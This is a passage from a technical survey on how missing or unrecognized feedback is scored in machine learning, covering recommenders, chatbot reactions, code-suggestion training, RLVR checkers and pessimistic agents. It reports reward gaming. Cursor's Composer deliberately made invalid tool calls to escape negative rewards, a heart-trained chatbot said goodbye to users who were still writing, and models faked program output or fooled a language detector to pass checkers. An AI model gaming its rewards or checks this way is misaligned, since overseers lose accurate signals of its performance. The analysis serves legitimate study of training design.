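A reward-focused trainer with $\epsilon=0.05$, $\mu^+=0.1$ and $\mu^-=0.9$ is silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones, so a single silence divides the odds that the move was right by about 6. An explicit reward multiplies those odds by 19. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values of $\mu$ swapped, silence multiplies the odds by about 6. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence gives no information.

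The paper's first algorithm, SABL, applies this model with values of $\mu$ that the designer chooses, while the second, I-SABL, infers them. Where explicit feedback has shown which move is right, I-SABL can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves, then use the result to interpret silence elsewhere.

Loftin and colleagues tested both with simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target behaviors. The next table gives the average number of steps before the algorithm identified the right behavior. "Failed" means that in most runs it didn't.

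| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, silence ignored | SABL, silence as disapproval | SABL, silence as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Treating silence as disapproval more than halved the learning time with a reward-focused trainer and prevented learning with a punishment-focused one. Inferring the trainer's strategy slowed learning only slightly by comparison. However, these trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms assume, and real people follow it less closely.

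With human trainers, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. Most sessions in that study were reward-focused, probably because Loftin and colleagues recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups. In three later studies with paid online workers, only about 11% of sessions were reward-focused and 86% were balanced, so there was less to learn from silence.

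The meaning of silence can also change during training. One participant rewarded every right move at first, then only some of them, and ignored wrong moves throughout. By the end, silence was no longer good evidence of a mistake. Neither algorithm models such changes.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to act as teachers by judging recorded moves in the game Pac-Man. The teachers were silent about 30% of the time. The agent learned better when the program counted silence as approval, even if the teachers had been told that silence would count as criticism.

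Part of the reason is that the experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so the moves were better than random. Labeling every recorded move good, without any human judgments, worked better than labeling every one bad. The best default for missing feedback therefore depends on how good the recorded behavior is, as well as on the people judging it. SDP's low labels were more likely to be right because they applied to random motion.

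### Unclicked items in recommender systems

Recommender systems have long had to learn from users who give no explicit feedback. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, point out that records of purchases and viewing contain little evidence of what people dislike. Their method treats a missing purchase or view as a negative, but gives it less weight than an actual purchase or view gets as a positive.

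Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, explain why a single weight isn't enough. In their model, a user clicks an item only if she has seen it, with probability $\theta$, and it is relevant to her, with probability $\gamma$, so the click rate is $\theta\gamma$. Suppose a popular film and an obscure one are both relevant with probability 0.8, but users see the popular one half the time and the obscure one 5% of the time. The click rates are 40% and 4%. Giving clicks ten times the weight of missing clicks raises the ideal scores to 87% and 29%, but the popular film still scores much higher because no single weight can change the order set by the click rates.

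Saito and colleagues propose inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the user saw the item. A click on the popular film then counts as 2 and a click on the obscure film as 20, so both films average 0.8. Because a few clicks with a weight of 20 make the estimate noisy, they also propose a clipped version that reduces noise but adds some bias. Both versions need a good estimate of $\theta$, which isn't included in the click data.

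*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Biased Continuous Feedback* (2023) explains that in recommender systems, the stage that finds candidates often treats everything a user hasn't interacted with as a possible negative. The stage that ranks the candidates can use harder negatives, which are items the user was shown and passed over. A chatbot response that gets no feedback is more like these items. The user has probably seen it, so the main uncertainty is whether a satisfied user would have reacted.

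### Love reactions as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold down a response and choose a heart emoji, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labeled a response 1 if it got a love reaction and 0 if it didn't, then trained a reward model to predict the label. Only about 0.1% of responses got one, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. Like a larger weight on clicks, this increases the scores without changing how an ideal model would rank the responses.

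Most of the zeros can't mean dislike. If half of the chatbot's responses were good, at most one good response in 500 got a heart, and about half of the zeros were false negatives. Han and colleagues describe the heart as a practical proxy and don't claim it measures satisfaction directly. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

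Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of love reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter language model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted love. They compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted love | Love reactions per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
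|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the higher weight is well established, but the 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual company.

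The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Removing such examples from the training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve these problems, since this one already predicted hearts well. A useful follow-up question is labeled a failure because it invites a reply instead of a heart. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for love only among responses that already score highly for helpfulness, which should rule out most of the needless goodbyes.

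### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Silence is better evidence of disapproval when approval takes one keystroke and immediately benefits the user. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests edits, which a programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

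$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. For any other threshold $t$, the designer can use a reward of $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one. The actual reward was more complicated and also depended on the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because $0.79\times1.28=1.01$. The main benefit was therefore fewer unwanted interruptions, which was the goal. These figures don't show that programmers got more useful suggestions overall.

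The log also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open system of the same kind that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who thinks for 11 seconds, or who types the suggested line by hand, is therefore logged as having rejected it. If people accept only half of the suggestions they find useful, a 25% threshold for acceptance amounts to a 50% threshold for usefulness, and the policy will make too few suggestions.

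Leaving cases unscored can be worse than scoring them low, as happened with Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that they originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. They solved the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

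Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward. An unscored option effectively has a reward of 0, so the model learns to prefer it whenever the alternatives have a negative expected reward. Labeling broken tool calls as bad worked well because they are bad, but applying the same label to clarifying questions would have been a mistake because they are sometimes the right response.

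Deleting an agent's edit is much stronger evidence of disapproval than not clicking a heart. The team measured Composer's progress partly by what users did after the agent edited their code. In a live test, its edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

### Equally good answers with unequal copy rates

A simple example shows what goes wrong when some good answers draw fewer reactions than others. Suppose a chatbot gives factual answers and conversational ones, and users like 90% of each. Users copy half of the factual answers they like, perhaps to paste into a document, but only 5% of the conversational ones. The copy rates are

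$$0.9\times0.5=45\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.05=4.5\%.$$

A reward model that treats uncopied answers as bad scores factual answers ten times as high as conversational ones. It would even score poor factual answers above good conversational ones. If users liked only 20% of a group of factual answers and copied half of the ones they liked, the copy rate would be 10%, still more than twice the rate for the conversational answers.

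Ordinary PU learning doesn't solve this problem. With equal numbers of factual and conversational answers, users copy 27.5% of the answers they like. Elkan and Noto's correction divides each kind's copy rate by 0.275, which gives 1.64 for factual answers, capped at 1, and 0.16 for conversational ones. The overall share of good answers is exactly right in this calculation, but the scores are wrong because the propensity, the chance that a satisfied user visibly reacts, differs between the two kinds.

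The harm depends on which responses training compares. Many methods compare only responses to the same prompt. If propensity depends on the prompt alone, copy rates still rank those responses correctly, although the differences between them are smaller where people rarely copy. The ranking can be wrong when responses to the same prompt differ in how strongly they invite a reaction. A user who asks how to rename a hundred files might copy a script, but follow an equally good explanation of which menu to use without copying anything. Similarly, Meta's goodbyes invited reactions more strongly than follow-up questions did.

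### Dividing the silent cases

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to handle false negatives and unequal propensities together. They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is disposed to act. Let $p$ be the probability that she likes it and $q$ the probability that she is disposed to act. If the two are independent given the prompt and answer, the probability of a copy is $pq$ and the probability of silence is $1-pq$.

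A user who copied an answer must have liked it. Silence has three possible explanations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each is its share of all cases divided by the probability of silence. The last two columns apply the formulas to the example.

| Explanation for silence | Probability, given silence | Factual answer | Conversational answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked it, not disposed to act | $\dfrac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$ | 81.8% | 89.5% |
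| Disliked it, disposed to act | $\dfrac{(1-p)q}{1-pq}$ | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| Disliked it, not disposed to act | $\dfrac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}$ | 9.1% | 9.9% |

The three numerators add up to $1-pq$, so the probabilities add up to 1. With the right values of $p$ and $q$, ImplicitRM would count an uncopied conversational answer as about 90% liked, whereas the naive method counts it as entirely disliked.

Since $p$ and $q$ are unknown, ImplicitRM estimates them with two small networks. Each training step uses the current estimates to divide the cases without feedback among the three groups, then adjusts both networks to fit that division. The network for $p$ becomes the reward model.

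### How ImplicitRM performed

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on the same simulated logs as the PU losses. The table compares it with the naive model, with "debiased" methods that use propensities but still treat missing feedback as dislike, and with PU and noisy-label methods. The measure is again the share of the variation in the true labels that each method explained. The two middle rows show the best method in each group for each dataset.

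| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best debiased method | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Best PU or noisy-label method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM beat the best alternative on all three datasets, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. However, SelectMix, a noisy-label method, had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

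The advantage over the naive model was much larger when few satisfied users reacted. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers got a reaction and about 0.10 when 90% did. Treating silence as dislike is therefore a reasonable shortcut if nearly every satisfied user responds, which is more plausible for code suggestions than for heart reactions.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models on safety. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with ImplicitRM, a judge rated 92.6% of its responses to one set of harmful requests as safe, compared with 83.8% for the naive reward model and 90.6% for the best alternative. Under the judge's instructions, refusals counted as safe, and the paper reports no measure of helpfulness, so the results don't show whether the model refused too often.

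The simulated feedback has a more serious limitation. According to the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues assigned different chances of acting to liked and disliked answers, then hid positive labels at random to get the desired number. Disliked answers never get a copy, so their chance of acting doesn't affect the data. Every liked answer had the same chance of keeping its label, as ordinary PU learning assumes. The experiments therefore show that ImplicitRM handles false negatives well, but they don't test it on cases like the factual and conversational answers. Its lead over PU methods must come from something other than correcting for unequal propensities among liked answers.

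The paper's tests of ImplicitRM's separate parts don't settle the matter, because its text and table disagree about which of two reduced versions lacked the correction for false negatives and which lacked the correction for propensity. Both versions did worse than the full method, scoring 0.24 and 0.22 on HelpSteer.

### What separates preference from propensity

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are right, meaning that on average it equals the loss with complete labels. But the group probabilities depend on $p$ and $q$, which training is supposed to find. Only the product of $p$ and $q$ can be estimated from feedback, which leaves the ambiguity that Bekker and Davis describe. A low copy rate can mean that users like few answers or that they seldom react.

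ImplicitRM's own training steps can't resolve this. Suppose it has unlimited data about one kind of answer, with a copy rate of $s$. Its new estimate of $p$ is the share of answers that users copied plus the share of silent cases it attributes to liked answers:

$$p_{\text{new}}=s+(1-s)\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

If $pq$ equals $s$, the right side reduces to $s+p-pq=p$, so the estimate stops changing, and the same is true for $q$. Any pair of values whose product is $s$ is therefore a stopping point, and the starting values determine which one training reaches. The next table shows the values that repeated updates reach in the example, in which users like 90% of each kind.

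| Starting values of $p$ and $q$ | Final $p$, factual answers | Final $p$, conversational answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 67% | 21% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 88% | 76% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 51% | 6% |

All three rows reproduce the copy rates exactly. The middle row comes close to the truth only because its starting values happened to be favorable. With equal starting values, conversational answers are rated far below other answers, much as they are in the naive model.

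A neural network learns from all the answers together, so patterns across many answers could in principle help separate preference from propensity. This requires the two to depend on the text in different ways that the networks can exploit. ImplicitRM gives both networks the same input and structure, and its equations stay the same if $p$ and $q$ swap roles, so nothing in the loss determines which network has learned preference.

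Designers need outside information to separate the share of answers users like from users' propensity to copy an answer they like. The most direct source is a random sample of explicit ratings. If users rate 100 conversational answers and like 90 of them, the true share is probably between about 83% and 94%. With a copy rate of 4.5%, the propensity must then be about 5%. The designer needs such a sample for each kind of answer that might have its own propensity, and has to persuade users who wouldn't normally respond to give ratings.

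A designer can also restrict what propensity depends on, for example by assuming that it depends only on the prompt. Any difference in copy rates between two answers to the same prompt must then reflect preference. The rates show which answer more users like, but not what share of users like each one. The assumption fails in the goodbye problem, where the response itself changed the chance of a reaction.

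An experiment with the interface gives only limited information about how many answers users like. Suppose a more prominent copy button, shown to a random half of users, doubles the copy rate from 4.5% to 9%. The chance that a user copies an answer they like has doubled, but it could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The result shows only that users like at least 9% of the answers.

Negative reactions help if people are as ready to give them as positive ones. If 4.5% of answers get a thumbs up and 0.5% get a thumbs down, equal readiness would imply that users like 90% of answers. But Loftin and colleagues' reward-focused trainers readily rewarded right moves and seldom punished wrong ones, so equal readiness is not a safe assumption. I-SABL could estimate the difference in readiness because the same trainer responded to repeated moves, some of which explicit feedback had already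 shown to be right or wrong. Chatbot logs rarely allow such a clean comparison.

Other behavior can provide evidence about users who never press a button. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye signals alongside users' stated preferences, and its model gave these signals much more weight than response length. What users write next may also provide evidence. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of such feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Interpreting these signals also requires explicit judgments, at least at first, because a long pause over an answer could mean either interest or confusion.

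## When a low default keeps good new behavior from being found

Ratings can correct a behavior's score only if someone sees the behavior, and a low default makes that less likely. The policy avoids the behavior because its score is low, so people don't rate it and the score stays low.

### A familiar option and an untried one

Suppose an agent can do a job in a familiar way that earns a reward of 0.5, or in an untried way that would earn 0.9. With a default of 0 for untried behavior, the agent always chooses the familiar way and misses out on 0.4 each time, or 400 over 1,000 repetitions. Because it never tries the new way, it observes nothing that contradicts the default. With a default of 1, the agent tries the new way once, finds that it earns 0.9, and keeps using it. If the new way earned only 0.2, the agent would get 0.3 less on one trial and then go back to the familiar way.

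Here, a new behavior is tried only if its default score is above that of the best known option. If that option earns 0.5, a default of 0.49 prevents a trial just as a default of 0 does. A neutral default can also become a low one as the policy improves. For example, a default of 0.6 leads to a trial when the best known option earns 0.5, but not when the best known option earns 0.7.

Language models sample their responses, so a low score makes a response rare without ruling it out. Suppose a new kind of response makes up 10% of the reference model's output and scores 0.5 less than the familiar kind. With the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, set to $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy produces the new kind about 0.075% of the time. If people then rate 1,000 responses drawn at random, there is a 47% chance that none are of the new kind. If people have never rated anything like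 the new kind, relabeling old data as the reward model improves doesn't help, but asking people to label uncertain cases can.

The high default looks much worse if the untried option earns −10. The agent then loses 10.5 by trying it, while a default of 0 would have cost nothing. In practice, the designer doesn't know which case applies. Suppose the option earns 0.9 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, one trial reveals which, and the agent will do the job $T$ times. If it can go back to the familiar way after a bad trial, trying the option changes its expected total by

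$$0.4\,pT-10.5\,(1-p).$$

If a bad trial is irreversible and the agent gets −10 every time from then on, the change is $T\,[0.4p-10.5(1-p)]$. The table gives both results for 1,000 repetitions. The last column shows the result of asking a person who knows the answer, which subtracts 1 from the reward.

| Chance that the option is good | Try it, with a way back | Try it, with no way back | Ask first |
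|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +396 | +291 | +395 |
| 90% | +359 | −690 | +359 |
| 10% | +31 | −9,410 | +39 |
| 1% | −6 | −10,391 | +3 |

If the system can go back after a failure, a trial is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 2.6%, but if it can't, the chance has to be above 96.3%, however many repetitions remain. Asking a person first is the best choice or very close to it in every row, provided the person can tell whether the new behavior is good. A low default is therefore easier to justify for a robot working near people than for a language model whose practice answers only a rater will read.

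### Rejected loan applicants

Banks face the same loop when a model decides who gets a loan. The bank sees whether borrowers repay, but it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If the model rejects a group of people who would repay, the bank doesn't collect the data that could correct the mistake. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, study a simple version in which the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan, loses 1 from an unpaid one and gets 0 for a rejection.

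Their remedy, Pseudo-Label Optimism (PLOT), accepts everyone in the first batch of applicants. For each later batch, it takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the outcomes of past loans.
2. Select at random some of the applicants this network would reject, and label them as having repaid.
3. Train a copy of the network on the real outcomes and these pseudo-labels together.
4. Lend to the applicants to whom the copy gives at least a 50% chance of repaying.

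The program then discards the pseudo-labels and keeps only the real outcomes of the new loans.

For example, a simple model might estimate an applicant's chance of repayment by averaging the outcomes of similar applicants. For a new kind of applicant, the only label is the optimistic one, so the estimate is 100% and the bank lends. After one default the estimate is 50%, and the bank lends again. After two it is 33%, and the bank stops. The optimistic label therefore leads to a couple of trial loans before the observed defaults outweigh it.

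Two trials may be too few, because even if 60% of a group would repay, there is a 16% chance that the first two borrowers both default and the bank never lends to that group again. A lender stuck in a false rejection like this loses about the same amount every year. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that in a version that gives pseudo-labels more weight, the lender's total shortfall grows at most logarithmically with the number of applicants. They assume that the mix of applicants doesn't change and that nobody's chance of repaying is close to 50%. At a confidence level of 95%, their formula makes one pseudo-label count for at least as much as about 158 real outcomes by the 100th applicant.

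Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT with a weight of 1 on three public datasets, none of which contains loans. The tasks were to pick out people with high incomes, people who responded to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. PLOT clearly did best on the digits. On the other two tasks it was competitive with the alternatives, which included a greedy method that follows its current model's predictions, so the loop doesn't always do much damage. PLOT was three to five times as likely to overturn a wrong rejection as a correct one.

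The experiment would be more expensive with real loans, because a default usually costs the lender far more than a repaid loan earns. If the loss is ten times the profit, lending is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 91%, and each default on a loan approved out of optimism cancels the profit from ten repaid loans.

### Optimistic rewards for recorded behavior

A robot may need hundreds of correct actions to reach anything new, whereas a lender can test a new kind of applicant with a single decision. In *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present ExPLORe, a method that uses recordings of earlier behavior to help an agent explore. The recordings have no rewards, and the agent gets a reward signal only when it succeeds at the task.

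As the agent acts, ExPLORe trains a reward model $r_\theta$ on the rewards it receives. It also trains a network $f_\phi$ to reproduce the outputs of a second network, $\bar f$, whose random weights never change. As in *From Curiosity to Caution*, the prediction error measures novelty, but ExPLORe adds it to the reward instead of subtracting it. Each recorded transition gets the reward

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\frac{1}{L}\,\lVert f_\phi(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\rVert^2,$$

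where $L$ is the number of outputs. Half of each training batch comes from the recordings and half from the agent's own experience. Once the agent has visited a recorded state, the novelty term shrinks and the label approaches the true reward.

Exploration bonuses usually apply to the agent's own experience, so they reward it for going slightly beyond where it has been. Bonuses on recordings can draw the agent toward a distant place it has never been near, and the recordings show how to get there.

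Li and colleagues tested ExPLORe on 12 simulated tasks: six in which a four-legged robot has to find a goal in a maze, three with a robot hand, and three in which a robot arm learns from camera images. They ran each method 10 times per task, or 20 times for the arm tasks. One alternative, MinR, gave every recorded transition the lowest possible reward, as UDS does. Another used the reward model's prediction without the novelty term.

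ExPLORe was the only method that largely matched an agent given the true rewards for all the recordings. It came very close in the mazes and with the robot hand, but less close with the arm. In the mazes, the true reward is −1 everywhere except near the goal, where it is 0, so MinR's low default of −1 was correct for nearly every recorded step. ExPLORe's labels were deliberately too high, but they worked better because they gave the agent a reason to check each part of the maze.

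Optimism helped less where the recordings already showed how to do the task. The robot hand's recordings included expert demonstrations and many imitations of them, and predicted rewards worked about as well without the novelty term. With 100 times as many recordings for the arm, a method that starts each attempt by imitating the recordings also matched the agent with true rewards, and ExPLORe lost its advantage.

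Li and colleagues also removed parts of the recordings for one large maze. When they kept only a random 1% of the transitions, ExPLORe still performed almost as well as the agent with true rewards. When they removed every movement toward the goal, ExPLORe succeeded and the agent with true rewards failed. When they removed everything near the goal, ExPLORe never succeeded, because its bonuses gave the agent no reason to go beyond the recordings. Adding a novelty bonus to the agent's own experience fixed this.

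In all these tasks, the agent observes the true reward as soon as it reaches a state. A reward model trained on human judgments gets this information only when people rate the behavior. ExPLORe's novelty bonus would shrink after a few visits even if nobody had rated them, leaving the behavior with whatever score the reward model gave it. With human feedback, tying the bonus to uncertainty about the reward, as RUNE does, makes more sense because the bonus then falls as ratings come in.

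### Correct answers that a checker doesn't recognize

Language model training can have a low default even without human raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if it can match them. Every other answer gets 0, including correct answers written in a form that the program can't match to the reference.

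Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, four of them correct, and the checker recognizes only three of those. With GRPO, a common training method that measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average, the three recognized answers each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. Training then discourages the fourth correct answer as strongly as the wrong ones.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) measured how often this happens on a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A language model wrote four answers to each problem, and a widely used rule-based checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers, about 87,000, were correct. The team checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found that only one was wrong. The model wrote about a million answers in all, so the checker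 rejected at least 10% of the correct ones.

Other work is consistent with that estimate. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers* and report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The errors can also be concentrated on problems where good answers are hardest to find. In one of the studies, a language model that judged answers without a reference rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

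Many of the errors have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one popular checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a period to the end of an answer could get it rejected. Real answers don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the figures are better evidence of what causes errors than of how often they occur in training.

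Xu and colleagues found that, on average, about 20% of answers during training were false negatives, meaning correct answers marked wrong. Early in training, the rule-based checker marked every answer wrong for about 50% of the problems, while the language models used as checkers did so for only 35%. If all eight answers to a problem get 0, their scores relative to the average are also 0, and the model being trained learns nothing from the problem. So for roughly 15% of problems, the model had found a solution but got no credit for it.

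Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks every answer the rule-based checker rejects. It added 6% to training time. The table gives the final accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models, one for general use and one specialized in mathematics.

| Test | General, rules only | General, with TinyV | Mathematical, rules only | Mathematical, with TinyV |
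|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The large gains were on HardVerify-Math, a set of problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 percentage points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematical one. These tests may understate the benefit, because the team graded them with the rule-based checker, which rejects the same unusual forms. But every training problem had produced false negatives, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary mixture of training problems.

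### When false negatives only cause a delay

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems, which let them see the effect of false negatives alone. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer that contained a common piece of formula markup. The models learned more slowly at first, then stopped using the markup and reached about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker.

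In a more extreme test, the checker rejected everything written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other kept using English but repeated words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay.

Accuracy can therefore recover because the model finds another way to give the same answer, while the rejected form disappears. The loss may not matter if that form was a piece of markup, but it does matter to a user who wants an answer in English. Recovery also depends on the checker accepting some form of the answer. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal and can't improve at that subject.

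They also found a good reason for a checker to be strict. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write fake program output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of code generation in which the false positive and false negative rates added up to 70%. Models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for accurate checking.

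Replacing the rules with a language model can make both kinds of error more common. In another study from the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers produce more false negatives as policies get stronger, but that model-based checkers are easier to exploit. TinyV is a compromise because it can overturn only rejections. It can still accept wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that how often it does so is unreported.

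### Lost diversity and its other causes

A model that has learned to avoid a rejected form gives less varied answers, but RLVR can reduce variety even when the checker is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a network so that connected points have different colors. Every correct solution earns the same reward. A program tests each solution directly and identifies which one it is, so unrecognized solutions are unlikely to explain a loss of variety.

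Diversity here means the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. In a model with 3 billion parameters, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of problem and three training methods. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. Afterward, the number was as low as 22.

One cause is that training reinforces only the solutions in the current sample. With 16 answers per problem, a solution the model gives 1% of the time is missing from 85% of samples. Training makes the solutions that do appear more likely, so the missing one becomes even rarer. Zhou (2026) calls this an "absence-of-evidence failure" in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. It resembles the loop in the example with 0.5 and 0.9, but here no label is wrong, and the missing solution would get full reward if the model produced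 it.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct one. Further training on such a problem can add little to what the model can solve, but it keeps concentrating probability on the favored answers.

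A false negative is different because the reward itself favors one correct solution over another. Suppose a model starts out giving one correct solution 30% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both earn a reward of 1, the ideal policy under the usual KL penalty keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. If the checker doesn't recognize the second and gives it 0, the ratio becomes about 445 to 1 with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.2$. The equal-reward case agrees with a result of d'Aliberti and colleagues, who show that equal rewards don't favor concentrating on one correct solution and that such concentration comes from the way training proceeds.

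The two problems also need different remedies. d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first correct example of each solution and keep training on all the stored solutions equally often, which improved both accuracy and diversity across three model sizes. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) explains that changing the rewards of sampled answers isn't enough because it can't directly help a solution that is missing from the sample. But a program that stores only what the checker accepts will never store a correct solution that the checker rejects, so the designer has to fix the checker in those cases.

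It is hard to say how much of the lost variety in ordinary RLVR comes from each cause. ModeBench shows that variety can fall a long way without false negatives, and the experiment with English shows that false negatives alone can remove a kind of answer. To separate the two causes in a real training run, a designer could train the same model twice, once with the original checker and once with a more accurate one, and compare how varied the correct answers are.

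### Pessimism as a safety measure

The strongest argument for a low default comes from cases in which one bad trial is irreversible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent for such cases. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, and it considers many possible models of how the world works. At each step, it does the following:

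1. It ranks the world models by how probable they are, given everything it has seen, and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total probability.
2. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward under any of these models is highest.
3. It estimates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's expected reward is higher than the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is 0, the mentor chooses the action.

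Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it in advance. For any one event, the probability that the agent causes it before the mentor does is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to a world model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterward. Until the event happens, no observation can make this model less likely relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and the agent either avoids the event or defers to the mentor. The self-confirming loop is useful in this case, since the agent keeps its belief that the event would be disastrous by never testing it.

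A cautious agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. In general, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls toward zero.

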